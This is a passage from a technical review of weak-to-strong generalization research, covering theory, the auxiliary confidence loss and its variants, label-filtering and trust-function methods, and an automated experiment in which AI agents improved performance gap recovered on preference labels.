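A student that could eventually copy its supervisor may still learn the useful part first. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, learns fastest along directions in which the inputs vary most. For a simple linear student that starts from zero, the share of the supervisor's coefficient it has copied along a direction is:

share copied = 1 − e^(−vT)

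Here *v* is the variance of the inputs along that direction, and *T* is the amount of training (step size times number of steps).

| Amount of training | Copied where *v* = 1 | Copied where *v* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 5% |
| 50 | 100% | 39% |
| 500 | 100% | 99% |

*Calculated from the formula.*

If the truth lies mostly along the direction the student learns quickly, and the supervisor's errors along the one it learns slowly, the student learns the truth early in training and picks up most of the errors only later. This resembles the reward-modeling runs in which large students improved and then got worse. If the truth lies along the slow direction, stopping early keeps the student from learning it.

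In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed this kind of filtering, which they call spectral denoising, in linear regression with students that see each example once. In their model, it removes noise left over from the supervisor's training. A student with the same architecture as its supervisor can also benefit, so the denoising does not require a larger model.

The cited justification for using a linear model is research showing that regression on fixed features approximately describes how language models change during finetuning. This makes the mechanism plausible for language models, but it does not establish that their supervisors' errors lie in the slow directions. Whether they do could vary from task to task.

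Filtering can also remove errors caused by a supervisor's small size. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values. The supervisor learns from the true function with effectively unlimited data, so it errs only because it is too small. A larger student that stops training early learns the supervisor's components up to the complexity of the true function, but barely learns the more complex ones. This setup is closer to the 2023 experiments, in which supervisors were much smaller than students, but the result depends on stopping training at a suitable time.

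A shortage of weak labels can have a similar effect without early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyzes a student that has the same capacity as its supervisor and is trained to completion without added regularization. If this student has 1,000 coefficients and 200 weak labels, many settings of the coefficients fit the labels perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest overall size. That solution lies in a 200-dimensional part of the space, so the student cannot reproduce the supervisor's full function. Losing part of that function helps only when the lost part contains more error than truth.

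The last mechanism may partly explain the puzzle. If a student gets more parameters but no more labels, the labels could determine less of its behavior, leaving more to pretraining. This is an extrapolation, since the analysis compares models of equal capacity.

### When the student's error falls faster

Most of these results compare student and supervisor at a single scale. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student's advantage can grow as both models get more data and features. They also used networks with a random, fixed first layer and a second layer trained with a ridge penalty.

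In this model, error is proportional to n^(−γ), where *n* is the number of true answers the supervisor trained on. If γ is 2/3, then 1,000 times as much data reduces error 100-fold. If the student's γ is larger than the supervisor's, the student's error becomes a smaller fraction of the supervisor's as *n* grows.

No student can improve on the γ of an optimally tuned supervisor. But if the supervisor is poorly tuned and its error is mostly variance, a student with a suitable size and penalty will always have a better γ. In an extreme case, the supervisor regularizes so little that more data never reduces its error. For one choice of the model's constants, a student trained only on that supervisor's labels can still reach a γ of 2/3, the best any method could achieve on such data.

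The student can sometimes also reduce bias, the error that remains when a model is too small or too heavily regularized to fit the truth. This can happen even if the supervisor trained on noise-free answers, but only under narrower conditions, including that the student has more features than the supervisor.

With practically unlimited weak labels, the size requirement reverses, and the student must have fewer features than its supervisor. Only variance reduction can then improve γ, and because the number of labels no longer limits what the student copies, its smaller size must.

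The simulations matched these predictions closely, and the underlying formula for the student's error also worked on images of handwritten digits. The result is harder to apply to language models. It describes how error changes with the supervisor's data, whereas Burns and colleagues varied the student's pretraining compute. They also tuned their training settings on the smaller models, so badly regularized supervisors probably explain little of the recovery they saw. Bias reduction seems more relevant because it requires a larger student, but random-feature models do not include the pretraining that makes a larger language model useful.

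### The limit with unlimited weak labels

*Distillation Scaling Laws* provides the clearest experimental evidence that students eventually imitate their teachers. It reports that larger students lose their lead over their teachers when they have enough distillation data. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters.

The researchers also fitted a formula to their results, which has this general form:

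student's loss = teacher's loss + k(A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

*N* is the number of parameters in the student, *D* is the number of distillation tokens, and the other quantities are positive, with *k* depending on the teacher and student. As *N* and *D* grow, the second term goes to zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

The evidence for the limit comes from the measured losses. The formula is not independent evidence, because the researchers chose its form to have that limit. It also cannot describe a student that beats its teacher, since its second term is never negative. The researchers attribute the convergence to the larger student's capacity to represent its teacher, but acknowledge that this explains only the end point, not why students outperform their teachers before reaching it.

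This limit is compatible with the misfit bound. A student that trains only a final layer on frozen features may be unable to represent its supervisor, so it can keep its advantage however many labels it gets. A fully finetuned language model with thousands of times as many parameters as its supervisor can probably copy it almost exactly, so its advantage would have to come from what it learns first and from having few labels.

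When weak labels are few, a larger student's better pretraining may therefore matter more than its extra capacity to copy them. If so, adding many more weak labels should make large students copy more and reduce their advantage over smaller ones. Testing this would require varying the number of weak labels and the size of the pretrained student together, on a task where the larger model is not already almost perfectly accurate.

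## The auxiliary confidence loss: what it does and what it changes

In these simple models, a student avoids some of its supervisor's errors as a side effect of ordinary training. Burns and colleagues also tried to produce this effect deliberately with an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards a student for confidence in its current answer, even when that answer differs from the weak label. The loss greatly improved recovery for large students on the language tasks, but its effects have been much weaker in tests on smaller open models.

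### The formula

For a yes-or-no question, let *w* be the weak label, *f* the probability of "yes" that the student currently gives, and *r* the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0. If CE(target, prediction) stands for cross-entropy, the loss is:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(w, f) + α × CE(r, f)

The first term is the naive finetuning loss. The second uses the student's own rounded answer as a label, so this term falls as the student becomes more certain of the answer it already prefers. The weight α balances the two terms.

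The same loss can be written as a single cross-entropy. For a target *y*, cross-entropy is −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f), which is linear in *y*. Averaging two cross-entropies therefore gives the same result as averaging their targets:

loss = CE((1 − α)w + αr, f)

In this form, the student simply trains on an adjusted label, which mixes the supervisor's answer with its own.

Suppose the weak label is 0.1, the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and the rounding threshold is 0.5. The student's answer then rounds to 1.

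| Weight α | Target | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.10 | Moves it toward "no" |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | Lowers its confidence slightly, but it still prefers "yes" |
| 0.75 | 0.775 | Makes it more confident in "yes" |

Burns and colleagues used a weight of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They raised the weight steadily from 0 to that value over the first 20% of training. This warm-up presumably gives the student time to learn what the task is from the weak labels, since its own answers mean little before that.

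In the experiments, the rounding threshold was set separately for each batch (the group of examples behind one training update), rather than fixed at 0.5, so that half of the student's predictions fell above it and half below. If the student gave "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in a batch of four, the last two would round to "no" even though both are above 0.5. Without such a rule, the loss would reward a student that leaned toward "yes" on every example for becoming more certain of "yes."

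The rule is approximately right for any one batch. The language tasks used batches of 32, and if these are random samples from a balanced dataset, only about one in seven will contain exactly 16 true "yes" answers. In a batch with 19, the threshold would round three of a perfect student's "yes" answers down to "no." Burns and colleagues found that the balancing had little or no effect for most datasets and pairs of models, but significantly improved results in a few settings.

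### Disagreements that sustain themselves

In the example above, a student at 0.6 gets a target of 0.55 when the weight is 0.5, which still favors "yes." With the same weak label, a student at 0.4 would have its answer rounded to 0 and get a target of 0.05, which is a confident "no."

More generally, suppose the supervisor gives its own answer a probability of *c* and the student prefers the other answer. The target for the student's answer is then:

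target = 1 − (1 − α)c

This is above 0.5 whenever α is greater than 1 − 1/(2c). For a supervisor that is 90% sure, α only has to exceed about 0.44. At α = 0.5, the target favors the student's answer unless the supervisor is completely certain, and at α = 0.75 it does so even then. The disagreement can therefore persist, because the student's answer keeps producing a target that supports it.

Because of the warm-up, this protection begins partway through training. Against a weak label of 0.1, it starts after about 18% of training if the final weight is 0.5, and after about 12% if it is 0.75. Before that point, the weak label pulls the student back toward the supervisor's answer. Afterward, whichever way the student leans tends to become permanent, though what it learns from other examples can still change its answer to this one, and the threshold moves from batch to batch.

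The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true, so the loss protects the student's mistakes as well as its corrections. If the weak label is a correct 0.9 and the student is wrongly at 0.4, the target is 0.45 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.225 at a weight of 0.75.

Whether the auxiliary loss helps therefore depends on how often the student's early disagreements with the supervisor are right. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the student disagrees with it on 20. If the student is right on 15 of those and keeps all its answers, it scores 80%. If it is right on only 8, it scores 66%, which is worse than the 70% it would get by copying the supervisor. A large model with good pretraining is more likely to be in the first situation, which would explain why the benefit depended on size.

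### Effects in the 2023 study

The loss helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, the student's score would rise from about 67.5% to nearly 84%. With the loss and a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 came close to the performance of a GPT-3.5-level model.

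On most of the 22 datasets, the loss greatly increased how much of the performance gap the student recovered, and on many the student recovered nearly all of it, even with the smallest supervisors. But the loss made smaller students slightly worse. It also helped little, or did harm, when supervisor and student were close in size and on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on true answers.

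The largest students also had the higher weight, 0.75, which preserves a student's disagreements with its supervisor earlier in training and more strongly. Some of their advantage may therefore come from the weight and not from their size. Using the same weight for every student would separate the two effects, but Burns and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

Finetuning with the confidence loss also generally beat five-shot prompting with weak labels, which naive finetuning had not managed for the largest students.

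Two other measurements fit the idea that the confidence loss preserves what a student learns early. Students trained with it copied fewer of their supervisors' errors and gained less from stopping at the ideal moment. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, ideal stopping raised PGR by about 15 points with naive finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss, so the student evidently lost less accuracy late in training.

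The auxiliary confidence loss had little effect when the supervisor's answer was in the prompt. A student can learn to copy that answer almost immediately, perhaps before the loss's weight is high enough to preserve any disagreement with the supervisor.

### EleutherAI's test on open models

EleutherAI tested the loss on two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. It used 25 datasets, made up of the original 22, with SciQ counted twice (with and without its supporting text), and two others. Four of these had almost no performance gap to recover, which left 21 to compare.

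Their training differed from the original in several ways. They made three passes through the data instead of two and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They gave the confidence loss a weight of 0.5. Because they processed one example at a time, they set the rounding threshold at the median of the student's last 32 predictions. They scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one.

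Students recovered some of the gap on all 21 datasets. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of them, but the evidence for a typical benefit was weak. A one-sided paired *t*-test of whether the average difference is above zero gave p = 0.135. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and so depends less on extreme values, gave p = 0.079. Neither result meets the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

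The count of 16 out of 21 looks more impressive than these p-values. If the loss made no difference and each dataset were a coin flip, a count that high would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests also account for the size of the differences, so their weaker results imply that the loss tended to hurt more on the other datasets than it helped on the 16. The loss is therefore not very attractive to someone choosing a method for a single new task, because it would probably help a little but might hurt more.

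EleutherAI also noted that its models may be too small to show the effect. If GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, as the researchers assumed, an 8-billion-parameter student has about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute by their rough conversion. In the original results, the loss made little difference for students of that size. The GPT-4 parameter count is a guess, but the open models are clearly far smaller than the students for which Burns and colleagues saw their largest gains, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts those gains.

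#### Variants that did not help

EleutherAI tried two other changes to the loss, and neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy. One used the student's probabilities without rounding them, which turns the added term into a penalty on entropy, a measure of how undecided the student is.

This small change removes the property that lets the student keep disagreeing with its supervisor. In the earlier example, with the weak label at 0.1 and the student at 0.6, the entropy penalty pushes the student toward "yes" about one-fifth as hard as the weak label pulls it toward "no." By the same calculation, at a weight of 0.5, the penalty can never outweigh a weak label on the other side of 50% from the student's prediction, so it only slows the student's return to the supervisor's answer.

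The other variant, confidence-window loss, uses ordinary cross-entropy but skips examples on which the student is already confident, so the weak labels can no longer directly change those answers, right or wrong. EleutherAI set the cutoff at the median confidence of the weak labels.

In the group's experiments, relabeling the data and training simple classifiers on the student's activations did not consistently improve results either. The group concluded that naive training may already bring out nearly all the knowledge in models of this size about these tasks. It also argued that, because results varied so much between datasets, anyone using such methods would need some trustworthy labels to check whether a model had generalized as intended.

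### Beyond balanced yes-or-no questions

The balancing rule assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes," which was true of the datasets because Burns and colleagues had balanced them. Suppose only 5% of a bank's transactions are fraudulent. A threshold that splits each batch in half would label 50% of transactions as fraud, so at least 45% would get the wrong rounded answer. Burns and colleagues suggested estimating the right share from the supervisor's predictions, but a supervisor that reports fraud too often would make that estimate too high.

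They also tried two simpler losses that reward a student for moving its probabilities away from 50%. These helped in early experiments that trained only a linear layer, but in full finetuning they generally did worse than the main confidence loss. The simpler losses worked poorly when one answer was much more common than the other, or when the team left out the balancing rule.

Chess is a harder case because it has so many possible moves that there is no natural equivalent of putting half the batch on each side. Burns and colleagues considered this balancing practical only for tasks with few classes. Their best method for chess was bootstrapping through intermediate model sizes.

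Reward modeling fits the formula better because each comparison has two possible answers and the order of the responses is arbitrary, so half the correct answers should favor each position. Even so, the best method in the 2023 study was generative finetuning, and the study did not demonstrate a general benefit from the confidence loss. Wen and colleagues later tuned four earlier methods in chat-preference experiments, but the confidence loss was not among them. The best evidence on preferences comes from a study mainly about a different change to cross-entropy.

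### Reversing the cross-entropy

Ordinary cross-entropy treats the weak label as the target and penalizes the student for departing from it. Reverse cross-entropy swaps their roles:

reverse cross-entropy = −f log w − (1 − f) log(1 − w)

The table compares how hard each loss pulls a disagreeing student toward the supervisor, again using a weak label of 0.1. Each number is the slope of the loss with respect to the student's raw score, before the model converts it to a probability. A negative number means the loss pushes the student away from the supervisor's answer.

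| Student's probability of "yes" | Cross-entropy | Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

*Calculated from the formulas, with a rounding threshold of 0.5.*

Reverse cross-entropy pulls an undecided student toward the supervisor's label about as strongly as ordinary cross-entropy does, but it has little effect on a very confident student. The confidence loss with a weight of 0.5 instead leaves a mildly disagreeing student where it is and pulls a very confident one back, but only to 55% confidence in its own answer. Under either loss, a student can keep disagreeing with its supervisor even when the student is wrong.

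A closely related loss, reverse KL divergence, equals reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, compared both with their ordinary versions on preferences about harmlessness and helpfulness. In the main GPT-2 experiments, reverse KL produced a better student than ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of dataset and model pair. Reverse cross-entropy at least matched ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12.

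They suggested that the reverse losses make a student give more weight to the supervisor's confident predictions and less to its uncertain ones. This explanation is clearest when there are many possible answers. With only two, ordinary and reverse KL are both lowest when the student matches the weak label exactly, so any difference must come from how training reaches that minimum or from how the student spreads its errors across examples.

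The researchers then added the confidence term on the harmlessness data and found a modest improvement. The term consistently worked better with reverse cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy. Their largest model was GPT-2-XL, and they left open whether the results would hold for larger ones. They also warned that reverse KL might amplify a supervisor's biases, or its errors when the labels are extremely noisy.

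### Comparisons on larger open models

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to students of up to 14 billion parameters and tested two ways of combining ordinary and reverse cross-entropy. Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the two. Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy uses reverse cross-entropy for the weak labels closest to 50% and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest.

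The adaptive version exists because reverse cross-entropy works well when the supervisor's labels are uncertain. When Xu and colleagues moved all the weak labels close to 50% without changing which answer they favored, accuracy fell quickly with ordinary cross-entropy but stayed high with reverse cross-entropy. With a label of 0.501, ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student's prediction toward 50%, whereas reverse cross-entropy keeps pushing it, though weakly, toward a definite answer.

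The table shows average accuracy over six model pairs, three from the GPT-2 series and three from the Qwen series.

| Loss | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.23% | 67.36% |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.93% | 68.03% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 95.15% | 67.96% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 95.31% | 68.65% |
| Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy | 95.54% | 68.38% |

The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on helpfulness for all six pairs, by 0.6 points on average, but was worse on harmlessness for five of the six. The adaptive version beat ordinary cross-entropy for every pair on both datasets, but often by a small fraction of a point.

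These averages favor the losses with more settings. Xu and colleagues tried six versions of the confidence loss, five of the symmetric loss and four of the adaptive loss, and reported the best result for each, but they had no such choice with plain or reverse cross-entropy. They considered the confidence loss's warm-up hard to tune, which makes sense if the length of the warm-up determines when the student's early answers become fixed.

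Results from the larger students are a limited test of whether the confidence loss helps more as student size increases. On helpfulness, with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, the loss raised accuracy by 0.35 points for a 7-billion-parameter student and 1.7 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Without the loss, the larger student was less accurate than the smaller one (66.0% versus 68.5%). On harmlessness, the loss reduced both students' accuracy, and the larger student's fell more. The trend in the 2023 study did not reappear consistently over this much smaller range of sizes.

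Reverse cross-entropy can work poorly when there are many possible answers. On ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset, Xu and colleagues used an older vision model, AlexNet, to supervise two newer ones. Switching from ordinary to reverse cross-entropy lowered one student's accuracy from 61.7% to 44.7% and the other's from 66.7% to 54.6%. The adaptive version avoided these drops and raised the second student's accuracy to 70.0%. The confidence loss raised it to 68.1% but did not improve the first student's accuracy.

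Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for rewarding confidence. They show that, on average:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − reverse cross-entropy between them + student's entropy + remainder

A more confident student has lower entropy, which lowers this limit on its error. But the remainder depends partly on how far the student is from the truth, so it can grow if the student becomes confident in wrong answers. The inequality gives a reason to prefer confident students when the remainder is small, but it doesn't show that making any given student more confident will reduce its error.

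#### Science questions and reading comprehension

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* provides another comparison, with Qwen-14B as the student on three of the original language datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages, and CosmosQA tests commonsense understanding of short texts. The table shows PGR in percent for two supervisors, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B.

| Loss | SciQ (GPT-2) | BoolQ (GPT-2) | CosmosQA (GPT-2) | SciQ (Qwen) | BoolQ (Qwen) | CosmosQA (Qwen) |
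|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 46 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Product loss | 59 | −16 | 28 | 58 | 32 | 36 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 32 | −8 | 3 | 60 | 26 | 9 |
| Reverse KL | 48 | 6 | 31 | 50 | 34 | 31 |

The product loss, also from the 2023 study, multiplies the student's and supervisor's probabilities for each answer, then rescales them to add up to 1. If the weak label is 0.1, a student probability of 0.6 gives a target of 0.14, which still favors the supervisor's answer, while a student probability of 0.95 gives a target of 0.68, which favors the student's. When the two disagree, the target therefore favors the student's answer only if the student is more confident than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that this loss beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but did much worse than their main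 confidence loss. However, it needs no balancing rule, and they thought it might be easier to adapt to tasks where a model writes its answer.

*Vision Superalignment* (2024) introduced the adaptive confidence loss, a version of the auxiliary confidence loss for image models. The adaptive loss did well on SciQ with the better supervisor but was worse than ordinary cross-entropy in four of the six cases.

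The original confidence loss improved recovery in four cases and made almost no difference in a fifth. In the sixth, BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it lowered the student's accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the supervisor's 64.9%. The other two losses that train the student partly on its own predictions also left it below the supervisor in this case, but reverse KL did not. The student scored 89.9% when trained on true answers, so it was capable of the task. A plausible explanation is that the weak labels were too poor to steer the student toward correct answers early in training, and the confidence losses then reinforced its wrong answers.

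This failure is some evidence against the idea that the confidence loss is most useful when the gap between supervisor and student is wide. GPT-2 is much weaker than the other supervisor, but the loss did not help more overall when GPT-2 was the supervisor. Reverse KL was the only alternative in the table that improved on cross-entropy in all six cases, although its gains on SciQ were smaller.

### What changing the loss cannot fix

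Reverse KL is one of the f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several f-divergences as training losses. The two losses that included reverse KL consistently beat cross-entropy. With noise added to between 10% and 40% of the weak labels, Hellinger distance, another f-divergence, held up best.

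They also proved that, for each of these divergences, the difference between a student's error and its supervisor's is limited by how much the two disagree. Changing the divergence may therefore alter which of the supervisor's errors the student learns first, but a student that eventually fits every label will still learn all of them.

The confidence loss partly avoids this limit, because the student's own answers change the labels it trains on. If the confidence term has a high enough weight, the student can fit those adjusted labels perfectly and still disagree with its supervisor. In the same theory, training with one divergence and a confidence term is equivalent to training with another divergence and a suitably altered confidence term. The two choices are therefore not independent, and a comparison that varies only one of them may miss a better combination.

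Finding that combination would usually require true answers. In the Waterbirds experiment, for instance, Liu and colleagues tried four weights for the confidence loss, from 0.2 to 0.8. By the formula above, a weight of 0.2 lets a student keep its own answer only when the conflicting label is less than 62.5% certain, while 0.8 lets it do so however certain the label is. People supervising a more capable model would have to choose between such settings without knowing how often the model was right when it disagreed with their labels.

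## Later methods for deciding when to overrule the supervisor

The confidence loss applies the same rule to every weak label. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead estimate which labels are likely to be wrong, then drop, replace or correct them.

Weak labels and unlabeled questions do not always contain enough information to decide when to overrule the supervisor. Li and Cai give an example with two supervisors, A and B, in which two possible truths fit the same unlabeled data. The best labels for the student give A's answers a weight of 5/8 and B's 3/8 under one truth, and the reverse under the other. A few true answers can be enough to choose between these weights, because the only number they have to determine is how strongly the truth correlates with the difference between the students that A and B would produce. Practical methods also use outside information, such as true answers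 to other questions or what the student already knows.

### Using the student's answer when it probably knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces a weak label with the student's own answer when the student can probably answer the question correctly. To estimate this, the method uses true answers from a different dataset, usually ARC, a set of science questions. It samples the student's answers to those questions, marks them right or wrong, and trains the student to predict from a question whether it will answer correctly.

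On the target task, the student trains on its own answer if this predicted probability is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on a slightly adjusted weak label:

adjusted label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of similar questions in the batch

The adjustment can change which answer a label favors only if the supervisor was nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between about 44% and 56%. Overruling a confident supervisor therefore depends almost entirely on the student's own answers.

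With Qwen-14B as the student, this method had a higher PGR than the confidence loss on all three datasets and with both supervisors. It also avoided the confidence loss's failure on BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, where its PGR was 15%. The table shows what each part of the method contributed when the supervisor was Qwen-1.8B.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 45% | 18% | 21% |
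| Adjusted weak labels | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| Weak labels plus ARC training, no selection | 64% | 33% | 30% |
| Selection, no adjustment | 67% | 38% | 38% |
| Full method | 71% | 41% | 45% |

*PGR with a 14-billion-parameter student.*

The third row matters because it uses the extra true answers without using them to choose labels. On SciQ and BoolQ, it accounts for most of the improvement over weak labels alone, so much of the benefit there may come from additional correct training data. Selection clearly adds something on CosmosQA. The SciQ figures also exaggerate small differences, since the supervisor and ceiling were only 9.6 points apart.

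The researchers tested only one student size. If a student has little knowledge of a task, the method should fall back on weak labels, but only if it can detect this. A predictor trained on ARC did so well on SciQ, with a ROC AUC of 0.89, but scored 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which is slightly worse than guessing. Where detection fails, a student could end up training on its own wrong answers.

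### Filtering labels without losing the hard questions

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, judge a label by the supervisor's consistency. Their method needs no true answers, except to choose its settings, and has two stages:

1. The supervisor writes ten step-by-step solutions to each math problem. If enough of them reach the same answer, the problem goes into the training set with that answer. The student then trains on this set.
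2. The trained student writes ten solutions to each discarded problem. Problems on which it is consistent join the training set, and a fresh copy of the original large model trains on the combined set.

The second stage exists because filtering removes hard problems. As the researchers raised the required agreement to 100%, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Stricter filtering kept making the labels more accurate, but beyond a certain point it made the student worse.

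The supervisors were the chat models Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek, with 7 billion. MATH, one of the two tests, has harder problems than GSM8K.

| Student | Test | All weak labels | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 67B | MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

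*PGR with the best agreement thresholds.*

Most of the improvement came from the first filter, but the second also helped. In a test with Llama 3 on GSM8K, adding the filtered relabeled problems raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.5%, while adding them without filtering lowered it to 78.8%.

A PGR above 1 means that students did better with selected weak solutions than with the datasets' own solutions, so the "ceiling" was not the best these models could do. The MATH scores come from only 500 problems. On 5,000 problems, the DeepSeek student's PGR fell from 1.27 to 1.07, still above 1. The best thresholds varied between tasks, from 30–40% agreement for DeepSeek on MATH to 60% or more elsewhere, and someone without true answers would have to guess which threshold to use.

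The study tested only one student size per family, so it cannot show a trend with student size. The DeepSeek student was poor at the task, solving only about 20% of the MATH problems even after training on true answers. The method still worked for this student, with lower thresholds.

Another way to judge a label is to check whether several supervisors agree on it. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models that score each step of an argument about biology, and also checks whether the supervisors agree on similar steps.

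### Trust functions

A supervisor can be consistently wrong, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues judge its answers by its internal activations instead of by their consistency. They first have the supervisor answer questions with known answers and record its final-layer activations at the end of each answer. They then train a small neural network, called a trust function, to predict from these activations whether the answer is right. The trust function scores the supervisor's answers to new questions, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

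For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the trust function learned from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and then scored labels on five other datasets. About 98% of the Qwen3-0.6B labels it kept were correct. The table compares students trained on these labels with students trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels.

| Student | Multiple choice, random | Multiple choice, trusted | Chess, random | Chess, trusted |
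|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 48% | 99% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| OLMo2-13B | 12% | 96% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 104% | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 93% | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 96% | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 101% | 0.95 | 1.13 |

*Multiple-choice figures are the share of the gain from true answers. Chess figures are PGR, calculated from the reported accuracies.*

These results are the best evidence on student size for any of these methods. Filtering helped at every size in both model families, and its benefit did not consistently grow or shrink with size. The biggest improvement was for OLMo2-13B on multiple choice, where random weak labels had provided little of the available gain. Even with filtering, the OLMo2 students recovered only about half of the gap on chess.

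The reason filtering worked depended on student size. The trust function tended to select easy chess puzzles, so the researchers also trained students on randomly chosen labels with the same mix of difficulty. The easier mix raised accuracy by 2.7 points for both the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter students, but lowered it by 1.0 point at 8 billion and 2.2 points at 14 billion. Filtering therefore probably helped the larger students because the labels it kept were more accurate, despite the easier puzzles. This fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that large students need hard questions too.

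A trust function does not rely on the student, so it can work even when the student's prior knowledge is poor, as with the chess students, which started from 0%. Filtering also helped when a student began only slightly ahead of its supervisor. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.8% before training, and its supervisor, Gemma 3 1B, scored 43.5%. Random weak labels lowered the student's score to 43.0%, while trusted labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with true answers.

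#### What a trust function needs

The main drawback is that the method needs true answers in the same format as the target task. A trust function trained on MMLU had an average ROC AUC of 0.92 on the other multiple-choice datasets, but one trained on chess scored only 0.56 on them. For chess, the labeled puzzles came from the same collection as the target puzzles. Someone who had them could finetune the student on them directly, but the study did not include this as a baseline.

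The researchers also used true answers to decide how many multiple-choice labels to keep. They counted how many the supervisor had got right and kept that number, up to 2,000. For practical use, they propose checking a small sample of labels from the target task. If *n* of the checked labels score above a chosen threshold, an upper limit on the error rate above that threshold is:

upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

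Here δ is the acceptable chance that the true error rate is above the limit. If 4% of 500 checked labels are wrong and δ is 5%, the limit is about 9.5%. In one test with a 10% target, this rule kept 16% of the labels and met the target. The guarantee applies to a single threshold chosen in advance, and trying many thresholds weakens it.

### Anthropic's automated experiment

Wen and colleagues asked AI agents to find better methods than the ones above, which people had devised. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had to learn which of two chat responses people prefer, using labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined new examples from these datasets with examples from two datasets not used in training, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

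Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- training on the weak labels
- training only on the supervisor's confident labels
- eliciting the student's own judgments, starting from its zero-shot predictions
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

The best performance gap recovered (PGR) was initially 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared their code and findings. The work cost about $18,000.

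Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas. These agents still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

The report describes five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The best method finds, without using any labels, a direction in the student's activations that separates the two responses, and gives more weight to examples where this direction matches the supervisor's label. It then adjusts the student to give confident answers that stay the same when the two responses swap places. A much simpler method, with a PGR of 0.68, trains on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them. This method is similar to one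 the researchers had tuned themselves, so better tuning may explain part of the agents' lead.

#### Estimating the supervisor's error rates

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, calculates a corrected label for each comparison. It uses a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to estimate quantities that cannot be observed directly.

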